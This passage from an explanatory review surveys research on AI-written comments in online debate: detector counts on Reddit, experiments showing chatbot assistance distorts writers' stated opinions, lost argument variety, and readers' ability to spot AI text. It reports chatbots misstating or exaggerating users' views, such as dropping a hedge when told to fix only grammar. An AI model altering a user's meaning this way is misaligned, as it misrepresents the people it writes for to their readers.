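Comments from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 show some of the detector's errors. La Cava and colleagues date the first measurable increase to November 2022, which only loosely matches the release, since ChatGPT was available for one day that month. In r/teenagers, the detector already flagged dozens of long comments in April 2022. When the team read the early ones, they found repetitive text without punctuation and attributed it to primitive text generators. A simpler explanation is that the teenagers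 repeated phrases themselves, which raises the score because a language model gives a high probability to a phrase that has already appeared a few times. The 8.46% peak in r/teenagers may therefore include many false positives. Among opening posts, the highest peak was 7.53%, in r/socialism in the last quarter of 2022, and two of those three months came before ChatGPT.

Flagged comments received about as many votes as others. La Cava and colleagues made 102 comparisons, each within one community and one month, and found a consistent difference in 26. Flagged comments did better in 25 of those, including two months in r/politics before the 2024 US election. Seven of the 26 came from r/teenagers, where the flags are doubtful. The comparisons also did not control for topic or the author's popularity. Flagged comments in discussion communities averaged 419 words, against 253 for the rest, so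 readers may have been rewarding length. Where flagged opening posts differed from others, they tended to do worse, as in r/changemyview during one quarter.

### A comparison that cannot give a level

False positives matter less if researchers compare average detector scores instead of classifying individual comments. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares average scores from 2021–22 and 2024–25 in communities where people ask for information, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport. It then subtracts the change in hobby communities over the same period. If a detector gives comments by a community's non-native English speakers scores that are too high, for example, it does so in both periods and the error cancels out.

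For opening posts, the difference was 0.053 score units. To convert this into a share, Ibrahim and Zaki had four language models write posts from real Reddit titles, and these scored between 1.56 and 2.48 units above human posts. Dividing 0.053 by those figures gives 3.4% and 2.1%, so the share of machine-written posts rose by two or three percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby ones. For 223,775 comments, the difference measured with a second detector, Binoculars, was −0.5 points, with a margin of error from −3.0 to +2.2.

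The overall share of machine-written comments could still have risen a lot, because the method would show no difference if the share had gone from zero to 10% in both kinds of community. The sample also contains no debate forums, and the detectors had trouble identifying comments by newer models. Given one human comment and one by a language model, Fast-DetectGPT would score the model's comment higher 79% of the time for GPT-4o but only 55% to 66% of the time for the other three models, where guessing would achieve 50%. Binoculars would do so 70% to 94% of the time.

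### Political comments after ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) examines what people argued as well as how often they used AI. Using 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, it compares the change from the three months before ChatGPT's release to the three months after with the change over the same months a year earlier. It measures political slant by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress favoured in 2021, such as "gun violence" and "gas prices".

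Compared with the earlier year, liberal-leaning authors' comments moved left and conservative-leaning authors' comments moved right, each by about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because most comments score close to zero, Wang and colleagues calculate that this shift would move a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Average hostility fell by about 0.004 from 0.504, and average toxicity fell by about 0.002 from 0.173.

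They attribute the change in slant to chatbots' tendency to agree with whatever text they receive. In support, they report that AI-assisted replies moved further towards the stance of the post they were answering than human replies did. They identified AI-assisted comments with a detector that OpenAI published in 2019 to recognise text by GPT-2, a much older language model. They labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest "human probability" as AI-assisted, so the share would have been 30% even if nobody in r/politics had used ChatGPT.

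Comments in their sample averaged 34 words and a 28.6% probability of being human-written. The detector therefore rated comments, on average, as probably machine-written, although three of the four three-month periods came before ChatGPT. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the same OpenAI detector flagged only 1.7% of 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector's label may mostly separate long, smoothly worded comments from short, rough ones, and long comments have more room to echo the post they answer.

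The main results on slant and hostility do not depend on that label, but the slant result has another weakness. Wang and colleagues classed commenters as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to November 2021, and September to November is also the "before" period of the comparison year. Someone who rarely comments might have mentioned gas prices twice that autumn and so counted as conservative. Over the winter, their comments would probably return to their usual mix. This regression to the mean would affect the comparison year but not the ChatGPT year, so subtracting one year's change from the other's would make commenters look more extreme after ChatGPT even if they had not changed. The effect would be largest among people who comment rarely, the group in which Wang and colleagues found most of the shift.

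*Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) retracts a similar finding, its author's earlier claim that ChatGPT had narrowed conservative speech on Reddit more than progressive speech. Using a measure that did not depend on comment length, the author found no such effect in six million comments.

The fall in hostility does not have the classification problem, but hostility also fell in comments labelled human. Wang and colleagues suggest that people adapted to politer surroundings. Hostility may also have fallen because the midterm elections of November 2022 were over, and the comparison year had no midterms. A link between AI assistance and milder language is plausible, given how chatbots usually write, but a forum-wide change in one winter is weak evidence for it.

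### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent figures come from companies that sell detectors. In July 2026, Pangram published results for about a million posts of at least 50 words, which users of its browser extension had seen on five platforms and agreed to share. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported these results alongside a LinkedIn study by a competitor, Originality.ai. Originality.ai also published a report on Reddit, *15% of Reddit Posts are Likely AI-generated in 2025*. For Wikipedia, *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) gives a figure of around 5% and links to an October 2024 report. La Cava and colleagues trace a matching figure to a study that ran a detector from the company GPTZero on new English articles.

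| Platform | Detector company | Text counted | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Pangram | Posts over 250 words, 2026 | Over 40% |
| LinkedIn | Originality.ai | 3,368 long posts from 99 influential profiles, reported January 2026 | 53.7% |
| Reddit | Pangram | Posts and replies, 2026 | 4.4% |
| Reddit | Pangram | Opening posts only, 2026 | 11.6% |
| Reddit | Pangram | Replies only, 2026 | At most 1.9% |
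| Reddit | Originality.ai | 497 posts, 2025 | 14.7% |
| Wikipedia | GPTZero | Newly created English articles, 2024 | Over 5% |

The row for Reddit replies is the most relevant to debate, since most of an argument takes place in replies. When Pangram compared texts of similar length, opening posts were still about five times as likely as replies to be AI-written. None of these counts separates debate forums from the rest of Reddit, so the rate could be higher in a few argumentative communities even if it is low across all replies.

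In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, says the figures are probably a lower bound because people who install a detector tend to avoid AI posts. But others may install one because their feeds are full of AI posts, which would push the figures up. Spero puts the false positive rate at about one in 10,000. If that holds for Reddit replies, false positives account for very little of the 1.9%.

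Originality.ai's Reddit figures need more caution. The company flagged 13% of posts as AI-written in 2024, a rise of 146% since 2021, which implies that it flagged about 5% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Most of those must have been false positives. The increase to 14.7% in 2025 could also be chance, given a sample of 497 posts, and the company collected that year's posts differently.

Firmer evidence of growth comes from outside social media. Pew Research Center (2026) found signs of AI authorship on over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release. Pangram's detector, which Pew used, flagged a steady rate of about 1% of .com pages throughout 2021 and 2022, and 9.35% by January 2026. These data cover web pages rather than arguments between strangers, but they make it hard to attribute the growth in AI-written text to detector error.

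### Comments that escape the count

Many forum arguments are too short for detection studies to count. The average r/politics comment is 34 words long, which is below Pangram's minimum of 50 and far below La Cava and colleagues' minimum. Rob's three paragraphs might be long enough for both, but a two-sentence retort from the same chatbot would not be. 404 Media suggests that people seldom bother to generate a reply of a few words, which would make short comments more likely than long ones to be written by humans. That is plausible, but detectors are too inaccurate on short texts to confirm it. When *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) shortened essays in stages from about 300 words to 50, every detector it tested became less accurate. On short texts, detectors both miss AI writing and mistake human writing for AI. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the human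 texts that a detector mistook for AI averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it classified correctly.

Editing also lowers the count. In the three-word example, the chatbot picked the most likely word 60% of the time and averaged a score of 4 over 400 words. If a poster replaces one in ten of those words with something less predictable, the rate falls to 54% and the average score to 1.6, well below the threshold of 2.33. Posters can do this without trying to hide anything, just by rewriting the text in their own vocabulary. Someone who wants to hide the source can ask the chatbot for slang, odd phrasing and a few mistakes. Ibrahim and Zaki acknowledge that their calibration does not cover text written to evade detectors, and no detector can find an argument that a poster took from a chatbot and put in their own words.

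All of this lowers the published figures, but false positives raise them, so the true share could be higher or lower than reported. If Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 1% of long human comments, errors would account for most of the 1.28% peak in r/politics. La Cava and colleagues' threshold of 0.99 probably keeps the error rate well below 1% in ordinary prose, so some of the comments in that peak are likely to be AI-written. However, the repetitive comments in r/teenagers show that even a strict threshold does not prevent false positives in every kind of writing.

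## What happens to an opinion when a chatbot writes it

Nobody can see what posters would have written without a chatbot, so counting machine-written comments does not show how chatbots changed the opinions in them. Rob's readers see three assured paragraphs and cannot know that he would have written only two blunt lines on his own. Experimenters can make this comparison by having the same person state the same opinion twice, once alone and once with a chatbot, and showing both versions to strangers.

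### The same opinion in two versions

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 adults, who matched the UK census on age, gender and race, to write about their political opinions. Each writer received three propositions from a balanced pool of 100 that included one on compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. For each proposition, the writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three chatbots (mid-2025 versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT) then either wrote a new paragraph from the rating alone or the bullet points alone, or rewrote or improved the writer's paragraph.

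The researchers asked writers to edit the chatbot's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed it only 23% of the time, and the typical edit left about 96% of the text unchanged. They preferred the chatbot's version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraphs, so convenience hardly explains this preference. In about half of the cases where they preferred the chatbot's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

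Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes without knowing that AI was involved. The main comparison leaves out cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, because those writers would probably not have posted the chatbot's.

| How the writer or text seemed | Change with AI (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Relevant | +8.7 |
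| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

AI also changed readers' impressions of the writers. With AI, the odds that readers would place a writer above a given level of education were 5.3 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 84%. AI had similar effects on how rich writers seemed and whether they seemed to be native English speakers. Some writers, such as non-native speakers, would welcome this.

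The writers who came across worst on their own changed most with AI assistance. Those whose own paragraphs ranked them in the bottom tenth for confidence gained about 18 points, while those near the top gained fewer than three. As a result, AI-assisted writers seemed more alike, which may have made it harder for readers to tell a hesitant writer from a confident one.

To test whether the chatbot merely brought out opinions that people had expressed badly, Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions. They found that AI made the impressions less accurate. The test relies on the writers' self-knowledge, which may be poor about, for example, how well informed they are. It is better evidence on confidence, which writers are best placed to judge for themselves.

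An extra 4.5 points of extremity would be hard to notice in a single comment, but because the shift affects most comments in the same way, it would not cancel out over a long thread as random misreadings tend to. Someone who judged the town's mood from a hundred assisted comments would think supporters and opponents of the closure were further apart than they are. The distortions also seem to affect how readers respond, since in two later studies people trusted and agreed with AI-assisted text more when it was more distorted.

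The shift was smaller when the writer supplied more, but only a full paragraph made much difference. Over the 20 attributes with a 0–100 scale, the average shift was 10.5 points when the chatbot had only a rating and 10.2 when it had bullet points. With a full paragraph, it was 6.0 when the chatbot was told to improve the text and 4.8 when it was told to rewrite it. Rob's three bullet points would therefore have protected his readers hardly better than a statement of which side he was on. The choice of chatbot mattered less than the writer's input, with average shifts between 8.6 and 8.8.

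### Warnings, instructions and a partial repair

Writers wanted only some of these changes. When they rated how acceptable each would be from 0 to 100, they gave seeming clearer an average of 81. They gave seeming more extreme an average of 35, even though they had just approved paragraphs that made them seem that way.

Röttger and colleagues repeated the task with 669 new writers to test whether the earlier writers had been unaware that this could happen. Most of the new writers saw a pop-up warning before editing and again before choosing a version. Some were told that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, some that it makes writing clearer and more relevant, and some were told about all four effects. No warning reliably changed how often writers edited or preferred the chatbot's text. The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. However,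 a writer could believe the warning and still not notice which sentence in their own paragraph overstated their opinion.

In a third study, with 769 writers, the team tried to correct the text itself. The chatbots worked only from bullet points and, without correction, added 7.4 points of extremity. When instructed to preserve the writer's stance, they added 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

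A method called reranking worked better. The chatbot wrote ten candidate paragraphs, and two models trained on the first study's ratings predicted where readers would place each candidate, and where they would place the writer's own paragraph, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each candidate, the software calculated

δ = |candidate's predicted stance − 50| − |writer's predicted stance − 50|

where 50 is neutral, so a positive δ means that the candidate is more extreme than the writer. It multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme and by 0.448 if it was milder, because more writers had objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate. It then picked the lowest result. For a writer at 70, a candidate at 78 scores 8 × 0.688 = 5.5 and one at 60 scores 10 × 0.448 = 4.5, so the milder candidate wins although it is further from the writer's position.

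Reranking cut the added extremity by more than half, to 3.4 points, but writers then preferred the chatbot's version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. Reranking had also removed about 27% of the added confidence and clarity, which writers liked. Readers who find a paragraph extreme also tend to find it confident and clear, so it is difficult to reduce one impression without reducing the others. A company that sells a writing assistant has little reason to make a change that its customers like less.

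### Firmer with a side, vaguer without one

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, seem to have found the reverse. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. Among the 27 who had it write much of the text, the share of neutral essays was 69% higher than among people who wrote alone.

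The two results are compatible if a chatbot argues firmly when given a position and hedges when given only a question. The chatbots in Röttger's study always received the writer's position in some form, whereas people in the American study could paste in the question and use the chatbot's answer. The 69% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because the heavy users chose to rely on the chatbot, and people without a strong opinion may have been the most willing to do so.

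Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. One student had argued that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". A version of Claude told to correct only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and that America was not ready. It dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the comparison behind the conclusion. The models also received an expert's comments on each essay, including its content, which may have encouraged them to change more than the grammar. Even so, the experiment supports the LessWrong moderators' warning that chatbot editing can change a writer's meaning, although here the edit removed a qualifier instead of adding one.

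The heavy users' essays contained half as many pronouns as the essays people wrote alone. They also used statistics and expert opinion more often, and personal experience less. If Ines had a chatbot write her case against the closure, it might well replace what she has learned from years behind the counter with figures anyone could have found.

### More civil comments

Taking the anger out of an opinion might help in a hostile thread. Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, using Reddit threads hostile to gay people or Muslims. About a hundred Indians and Americans wrote what they considered constructive replies. Half wrote alone, while the others drafted a comment and then had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, rewrite it, usually with ready-made instructions such as to be polite or argue logically.

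Other participants judged assisted comments more constructive than unassisted ones in 64% of comparisons. Among writers who used GPT-4's suggestions, comments grew from 49 words to 73 on average, and an automatic toxicity score fell from 0.18 to 0.08. Writers accepted 62% of the suggestions unchanged. Several said GPT-4 had put their point better than they could, while others complained of "HR-sounding language".

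In 12 cases GPT-4 misstated the writer's opinion, especially when that opinion lay between the two obvious sides. One Indian participant wanted to protect gay people's rights but opposed same-sex marriage, and GPT-4 wrote a comment supporting it. This kind of error could do particular harm in a debate, since people with mixed views are often the ones who can show each side what the other has right. GPT-4 also favoured balanced comments more than people did. It rated a comment that balanced both sides as more constructive than one that argued step by step for a single side 84% of the time, compared with 68% for human judges.

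A chatbot can change the tone of a reply a great deal without reversing its verdict, though. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) used 50 human replies telling people who had asked for a judgement that they were in the wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer OpenAI model, rewrote the replies to be more receptive, meaning more engaged with the other person's side, while keeping the verdict. Measured receptiveness rose by an average of 2.7 standard deviations. That average overstates how well the method works, because the researchers kept only replies that had improved by at least one standard deviation.

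In both experiments, the instructions asked for courtesy. People who want to win an argument may ask for something else.

### Fewer arguments to choose from

Even if every comment were polite and faithful to its poster's view, the thread could still lose variety. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by people and by five language models on the same questions. The human essays came from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series that ended in 2018, and from *Boston Review* forums, where invited writers reply to a lead essay. In the basic test, the models received only the question.

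To find essays that made the same argument, Kim and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extract each essay's main argument and compare every pair within a debate. Gemini labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different, and the first two labels counted as a match. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 pairs by hand. They agreed with each other on whether the arguments matched in 90 pairs, and Gemini agreed with each of them in 93.

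An argument is unique if it matches no other in its group. Matches are more likely in larger groups, so the team calculated how often an argument would be unique in a sample of at most five. Suppose nine people answer, and one of them makes an argument that two others share. In a sample of five that includes this person, the other four come from the remaining eight people. There are 70 ways to choose those four, and 15 of them use only the six people who don't share the argument, so it has a 21% chance of being unique. The group's rate is the average of these chances over all its arguments.

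In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the debate over whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others wrote about religious purification, or about how futile it is to try to keep suburban life under control.

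The models might have been repeating debates from their training data, so Kim and colleagues looked separately at the six most recent *Boston Review* forums, published between May 2025 and February 2026. In these forums, 84.0% of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models' arguments. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, the check included only 30 model arguments, one per model for each forum, and Gemini was the only model whose training had definitely ended before all six forums appeared.

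The comparison also makes people look more original than they would on a town forum, because editors invite contributors who have different things to say, while ordinary commenters often repeat one another. The team also chose one representative argument from several attempts by each model, which hides any variation between attempts. When Kim and colleagues asked each model for a varied set of essays, 45% to 82% of its arguments were unique within the set. Even then, a typical model produced only about half of the different arguments that people had made, and the ones it missed were often narrow or unusual.

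This problem persists even when the user supplies the position. Kim and colleagues also gave the models a real contributor's main argument, background and tone. In 16 debates where people and models shared a main argument, 41.0% of people's supporting reasons were unique, compared with 18.4% when one model wrote on behalf of different contributors. The models' reasons also tended to be more general and therefore harder to check, with appeals to unnamed research where a person might cite the flooding caused by Hurricane Sandy.

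*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) collected 1.5 million petitions from Change.org, where members of the public seek signatures for their own causes. Users in several countries got an AI tool for drafting petitions eleven weeks before users in Australia did, which allowed a comparison. Petitions became more alike where people had the tool, but they were no more likely to reach thresholds for signatures or comments. The same was true of petitions by people who had written both with and without the tool.

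Yet Shahid and colleagues found that comments taking the same side in a thread were no more similar in meaning when written with AI help than without it. Their participants had to write at least 20 words before GPT-4 would help, so each rewrite started from that person's own thoughts. Abdulhai's participants who only consulted the chatbot also wrote essays about as varied as those of people without one. Starting from a person's draft does not fully preserve variety, because the student essays on self-driving cars all moved in a similar direction when models revised them. But the loss of variety seems to be greatest when the chatbot supplies the reasons.

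### In the middle of a quarrel

Most of these writers had no opponent, but for *Ronaldo's a poser!*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) recruited 39 football fans to argue with each other about whether Lionel Messi or Cristiano Ronaldo is the better player. In each of 13 sessions, two fans took turns posting on a small forum. After about 45 minutes, a third joined and everyone could post freely. ChatGPT was the only outside source they could use. The researchers watched their screens, saved their ChatGPT conversations and interviewed them afterwards.

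Many participants found ChatGPT too neutral for the debate. One told it to play a "Messi's hater" and be very aggressive, then added an insult of their own because the result was still too tame. Another asked for a poem mocking two opponents' knowledge of football, and ChatGPT wrote it. Röttger's finding that AI makes writers seem less angry therefore applies when users don't ask the chatbot for anger. Still, 23 of the 256 posts contained a personal attack, fewer than one might expect from rival fans.

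Some participants did what Rob did, pasting in an opponent's post and asking ChatGPT to argue against it. The replies reused the opponent's material. In one session, Portugal's victory in the Euro 2016 final came up in six posts, as one fan's chatbot praised Ronaldo's leadership from the sidelines and the other's disputed it. Participants also chose which parts of ChatGPT's answers to post. One fan asked for both players' records in two competitions, posted only the one that favoured Ronaldo, and concluded that he was the better player. The most common fallacy in the posts was drawing a sweeping conclusion from little evidence. But participants had ChatGPT in every session, so there is no way to tell whether they would have argued better without it.

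Several participants used ChatGPT less once the third fan arrived. Writing prompts and reading answers took too long, and one fan began writing his own replies and used ChatGPT only for grammar and formatting. Others, left without a human ally, said ChatGPT made them feel less alone. A newer chatbot might be quick enough to keep up, but this suggests that pasted arguments may be more common in slow threads than in fast ones, because posters have hours to reply.

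In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five for live ten-minute discussions of cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. The control groups had no AI. Each of the other groups had one of four tools: a chatbot beside the thread, ready-made replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a comment.

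With the chatbot, the average comment grew from 19 words to 29. But participants in the chatbot groups rated one another's comments as less informative and of lower quality than participants without AI did, and all four tools led to more dislikes. Röttger and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI made paragraphs seem far more informative. The difference could come from reading many similar comments in one conversation instead of judging each paragraph separately in a survey. It could also come from suspicion, since participants who had a tool could guess that others did too.

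In the groups with the chatbot, only 13% to 16% of comments overlapped directly with what it had written. Where the tool offered ready-made replies, people chose one that agreed with the other person 49% of the time and one that disagreed 21% of the time. These participants were strangers paid to discuss oats, so they had little reason to argue. The football fans are probably a better guide to how people use a chatbot when they want to win.

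Röttger's writers also differed from forum posters in that they wrote paragraphs much longer than a typical comment, on topics the researchers had chosen. Leaving out propositions that writers knew or cared little about did not change the main results, so indifference does not explain the distortions. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people might edit more carefully when the stakes are higher. But their writers had to work out their own case before they saw the chatbot's, so they had something to compare it with. Rob had no paragraph of his own, so he would have found it harder to notice that the chatbot's expressed more certainty about other towns than he felt.

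## How well readers recognise AI-written comments

Ines might have saved herself half an hour if she had recognised that a chatbot wrote Rob's comment. Many people believe they can recognise AI-written comments, but readers' accuracy in published experiments ranges from about 40% to nearly 100%. Much of that variation depends on who the readers were and what the researchers asked them to compare.

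### Early experiments and misleading cues

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read the kind of profile that job applicants, dating-site users and Airbnb hosts write about themselves. People had written some of the profiles, and language models that predate ChatGPT had written the rest. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Paying them for correct answers didn't improve their accuracy, and neither did telling them after each profile whether they had been right.

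Participants agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would produce, so they were not simply guessing. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that they shared mistaken ideas about machine writing. Readers were 5% more likely to judge a profile machine-written if it had grammatical problems, although such profiles were 15% less likely to be. They also took long words and unusual word pairs as signs of machine writing, but both were more common in the human profiles. They took first-person writing and talk of family as signs of a human author, though neither indicated who had written the profile.

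Two of their cues, nonsense and repetition, worked. A separate group marked profiles that seemed nonsensical or repetitive, without trying to identify the source, and a simple rule based on those marks was right 58.8% of the time. So the profiles contained some usable evidence, but the misleading cues cancelled it out. Nonsense is probably a much less reliable sign of text from today's chatbots.

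*Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) used a setting closer to a forum. Each of the 1,095 participants read two threads, each with an opening post and five replies, and marked the replies they thought came from bots. The threads came from an earlier experiment in which 36 people had talked with 30 bots running on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Participants correctly classified 42% of the replies.

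A score below 50% looks worse than tossing a coin, but it could simply reflect a habit of assuming that people are human. Bots had written about 85% of the posts in the collection that supplied the threads. Someone who marked 40% of such posts as bots at random would be right about

0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 43%

of the time. The number of perfect scores also fits guesswork. A coin-tosser gets all five replies in a thread right one time in 32, so about 66 of 1,095 coin-tossers would manage it for one of their two threads, and one would manage it for both. The actual numbers were 54 and two.

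The human replies may also have sounded less natural than ordinary posts, because the researchers had given the 36 people characters to play, described in the same way as the bots' characters. But *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found the same lean towards "human" among people trying to spot fake product reviews.

### Recent experiments with ordinary readers

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot reliably distinguish human-written news fragments from machine-written ones. They had 1,054 people rate fragments on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Over 2,318 judgments, fragments by humans and fragments by six language models received almost the same average rating, and none of the models stood out.

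This evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which left little human writing for comparison. The published figures also conflict, since 1,054 people who each judged at least five fragments, as the paper reports, would have made at least 5,270 judgments. Participants improved over their first 15 to 20 fragments, then got worse after about 30 and increasingly called the news fake. This change over time may be the most useful detail, since a busy thread can easily run to more than 30 comments.

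In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 participants real Reddit discussions, each beside an imitation with the same number of comments written by GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 70B. Participants picked out the human discussion in 61% of 1,205 comparisons. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama 3 (56%), which the researchers suggest is because Llama 3 was trained on more social media conversation. Longer discussions were not reliably easier to judge, and participants did little better than chance on those with 16 comments.

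Bouleimen and colleagues looked for cues that work in the explanations given by the 58 participants who were right at least 80% of the time. About half mentioned tone, especially a lack of sarcasm and humour. Others mentioned formality, politeness and commenters who agreed with one another too readily. Some said the AI comments were longer, although the researchers had told the models to match the human word counts.

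These 58 may not have been especially good judges. Participants saw about six pairs each, and if all 203 had the same 61% chance of being right on every pair, about 51 of them would still have got at least five out of six. Their cues are plausible, but some came from people who scored well by luck.

Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, took questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where moderators verify the medical professionals. Each of 252 people in the UK read three questions, each with one reply from either a verified professional or GPT-3.5, and judged which had written it. On average they identified 2.02 of three replies about back pain correctly, but only 1.42 of three about diabetes. Guessing would give an average of 1.5. People who lived with the condition, or with someone who had it, did no better than others, and neither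 did people who had just worked through three practice replies with feedback and notes on typical signs of AI writing.

Shulman and colleagues suggest that diabetes is the more complex subject, but the replies themselves may matter more. Twenty-nine participants remarked on the emotion in the AI-written diabetes advice, compared with one for back pain. One participant thought a reply was too responsive to the patient's worries to have come from a computer. Each condition had only three questions, so one or two unusually warm replies from GPT-3.5 could account for most of the difference.

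Readers' confidence was a poor sign of their accuracy in a Czech experiment. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 people 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. One passage in each pair came from a collection ranging from fiction to blogs, and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Participants who received no feedback picked the human passage 55.4% of the time, but were right less than half the time when they gave the highest confidence rating. One reason is that they tended to take the more readable passage for the human one. Their odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times as high when they found the human passage easier to read.

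### Readers who do well

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half to the same headlines. Four of the freelancers did not use chatbots for writing. They caught 56.7% of GPT-4o's articles but also flagged 51.7% of the human ones, and still rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The other five often used chatbots for editing, copywriting or similar work. They caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones.

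Russell and colleagues noticed the first of these five readers because that person had done so well, which would exaggerate the result if it rested on that reader alone. They chose the other four for having similar experience, and all four also did well. The majority vote of the five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

Individually, the readers were less dependable. One caught at least 86% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. This reader had taken the contractions and slang in the o1-pro articles as signs of a human writer. Another reader wrongly identified 30% of the human articles in one round as AI-written.

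*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* used still more specialised judges. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) wanted to find the upper limit of human ability, so they had 19 students and researchers in language technology judge text in their native languages. Accuracy averaged 87.6% over almost 9,000 examples in nine languages.

Accuracy varied widely around that average. The judges were right about 99.8% of English peer reviews and all of the Russian news, but only 50.7% of Vietnamese Wikipedia passages and 50.1% of Arabic tweets. The tweets are the texts most like a short forum comment. One student judged 900 of them, one at a time, and in some dialects took most of them for human. In Gulf Arabic, the student recognised 81% of the human tweets and 29% of the machine-written ones.

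### Why the results differ

| Study | Readers | Material | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | 4,600 online participants | Single profiles | 50–52% | 50% |
| Radivojevic and colleagues | 1,095 online participants | Replies in threads | 42% | Depends on the mix |
| Shulman and colleagues | 252 people in the UK | Single health replies | 47% and 67% | 50% |
| Milička and colleagues | 254 Czech speakers | Pairs of passages | 55%, or 65% with feedback | 50% |
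| Bouleimen and colleagues | 203 online participants | Pairs of Reddit discussions | 61% | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | 19 language-technology specialists | Mostly pairs of texts | 87.6% | Mostly 50% |
| Russell and colleagues | 4 people who don't write with chatbots | Single articles | About 52% | 50% |
| Russell and colleagues | 5 people who often do | The same articles | About 94% | 50% |

Experience with chatbots looks like the strongest explanation, but only Russell and colleagues compared experienced and inexperienced readers on the same texts, and they had nine readers. Milička and colleagues found that more frequent AI users did no better. However, they asked about any use of AI, and uses such as planning a holiday may teach people little about chatbot prose, whereas the five experienced readers in Russell's study read and corrected it for work.

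Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough to recognise AI-written text. Besides the patients in the health study, *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes peer reviewers who did no better than chance at identifying AI-written abstracts in their own field. Ines's years behind the counter would help her doubt the claim about shopper numbers, but perhaps not tell whether an AI wrote it.

Length explains some of the gap, since a specialist failed with the tweets while Russell's five succeeded with the articles. But short texts are not always harder to judge. Wang and colleagues cite a GPT-3.5 experiment by Chein and colleagues in which 203 people correctly judged 78% of social media comments and only 57% of news texts. How people normally write in a given place may matter as much as length. Casual comments are full of slang and half-finished thoughts that chatbots don't produce by default, whereas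 a good encyclopedia entry reads rather like a chatbot's answer.

Many of the higher scores also come from an easier task. A reader with a pair of texts only has to decide which one seems more like a machine's. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, gives a way to convert between the two tasks. It assumes that a text's apparent "machine-likeness" follows a bell curve, with the same spread for human and machine texts but a higher average for the machine ones. A reader who is right about a share P of pairs should then be right about single texts, half of them machine-written, at a rate of

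Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) ÷ √2)

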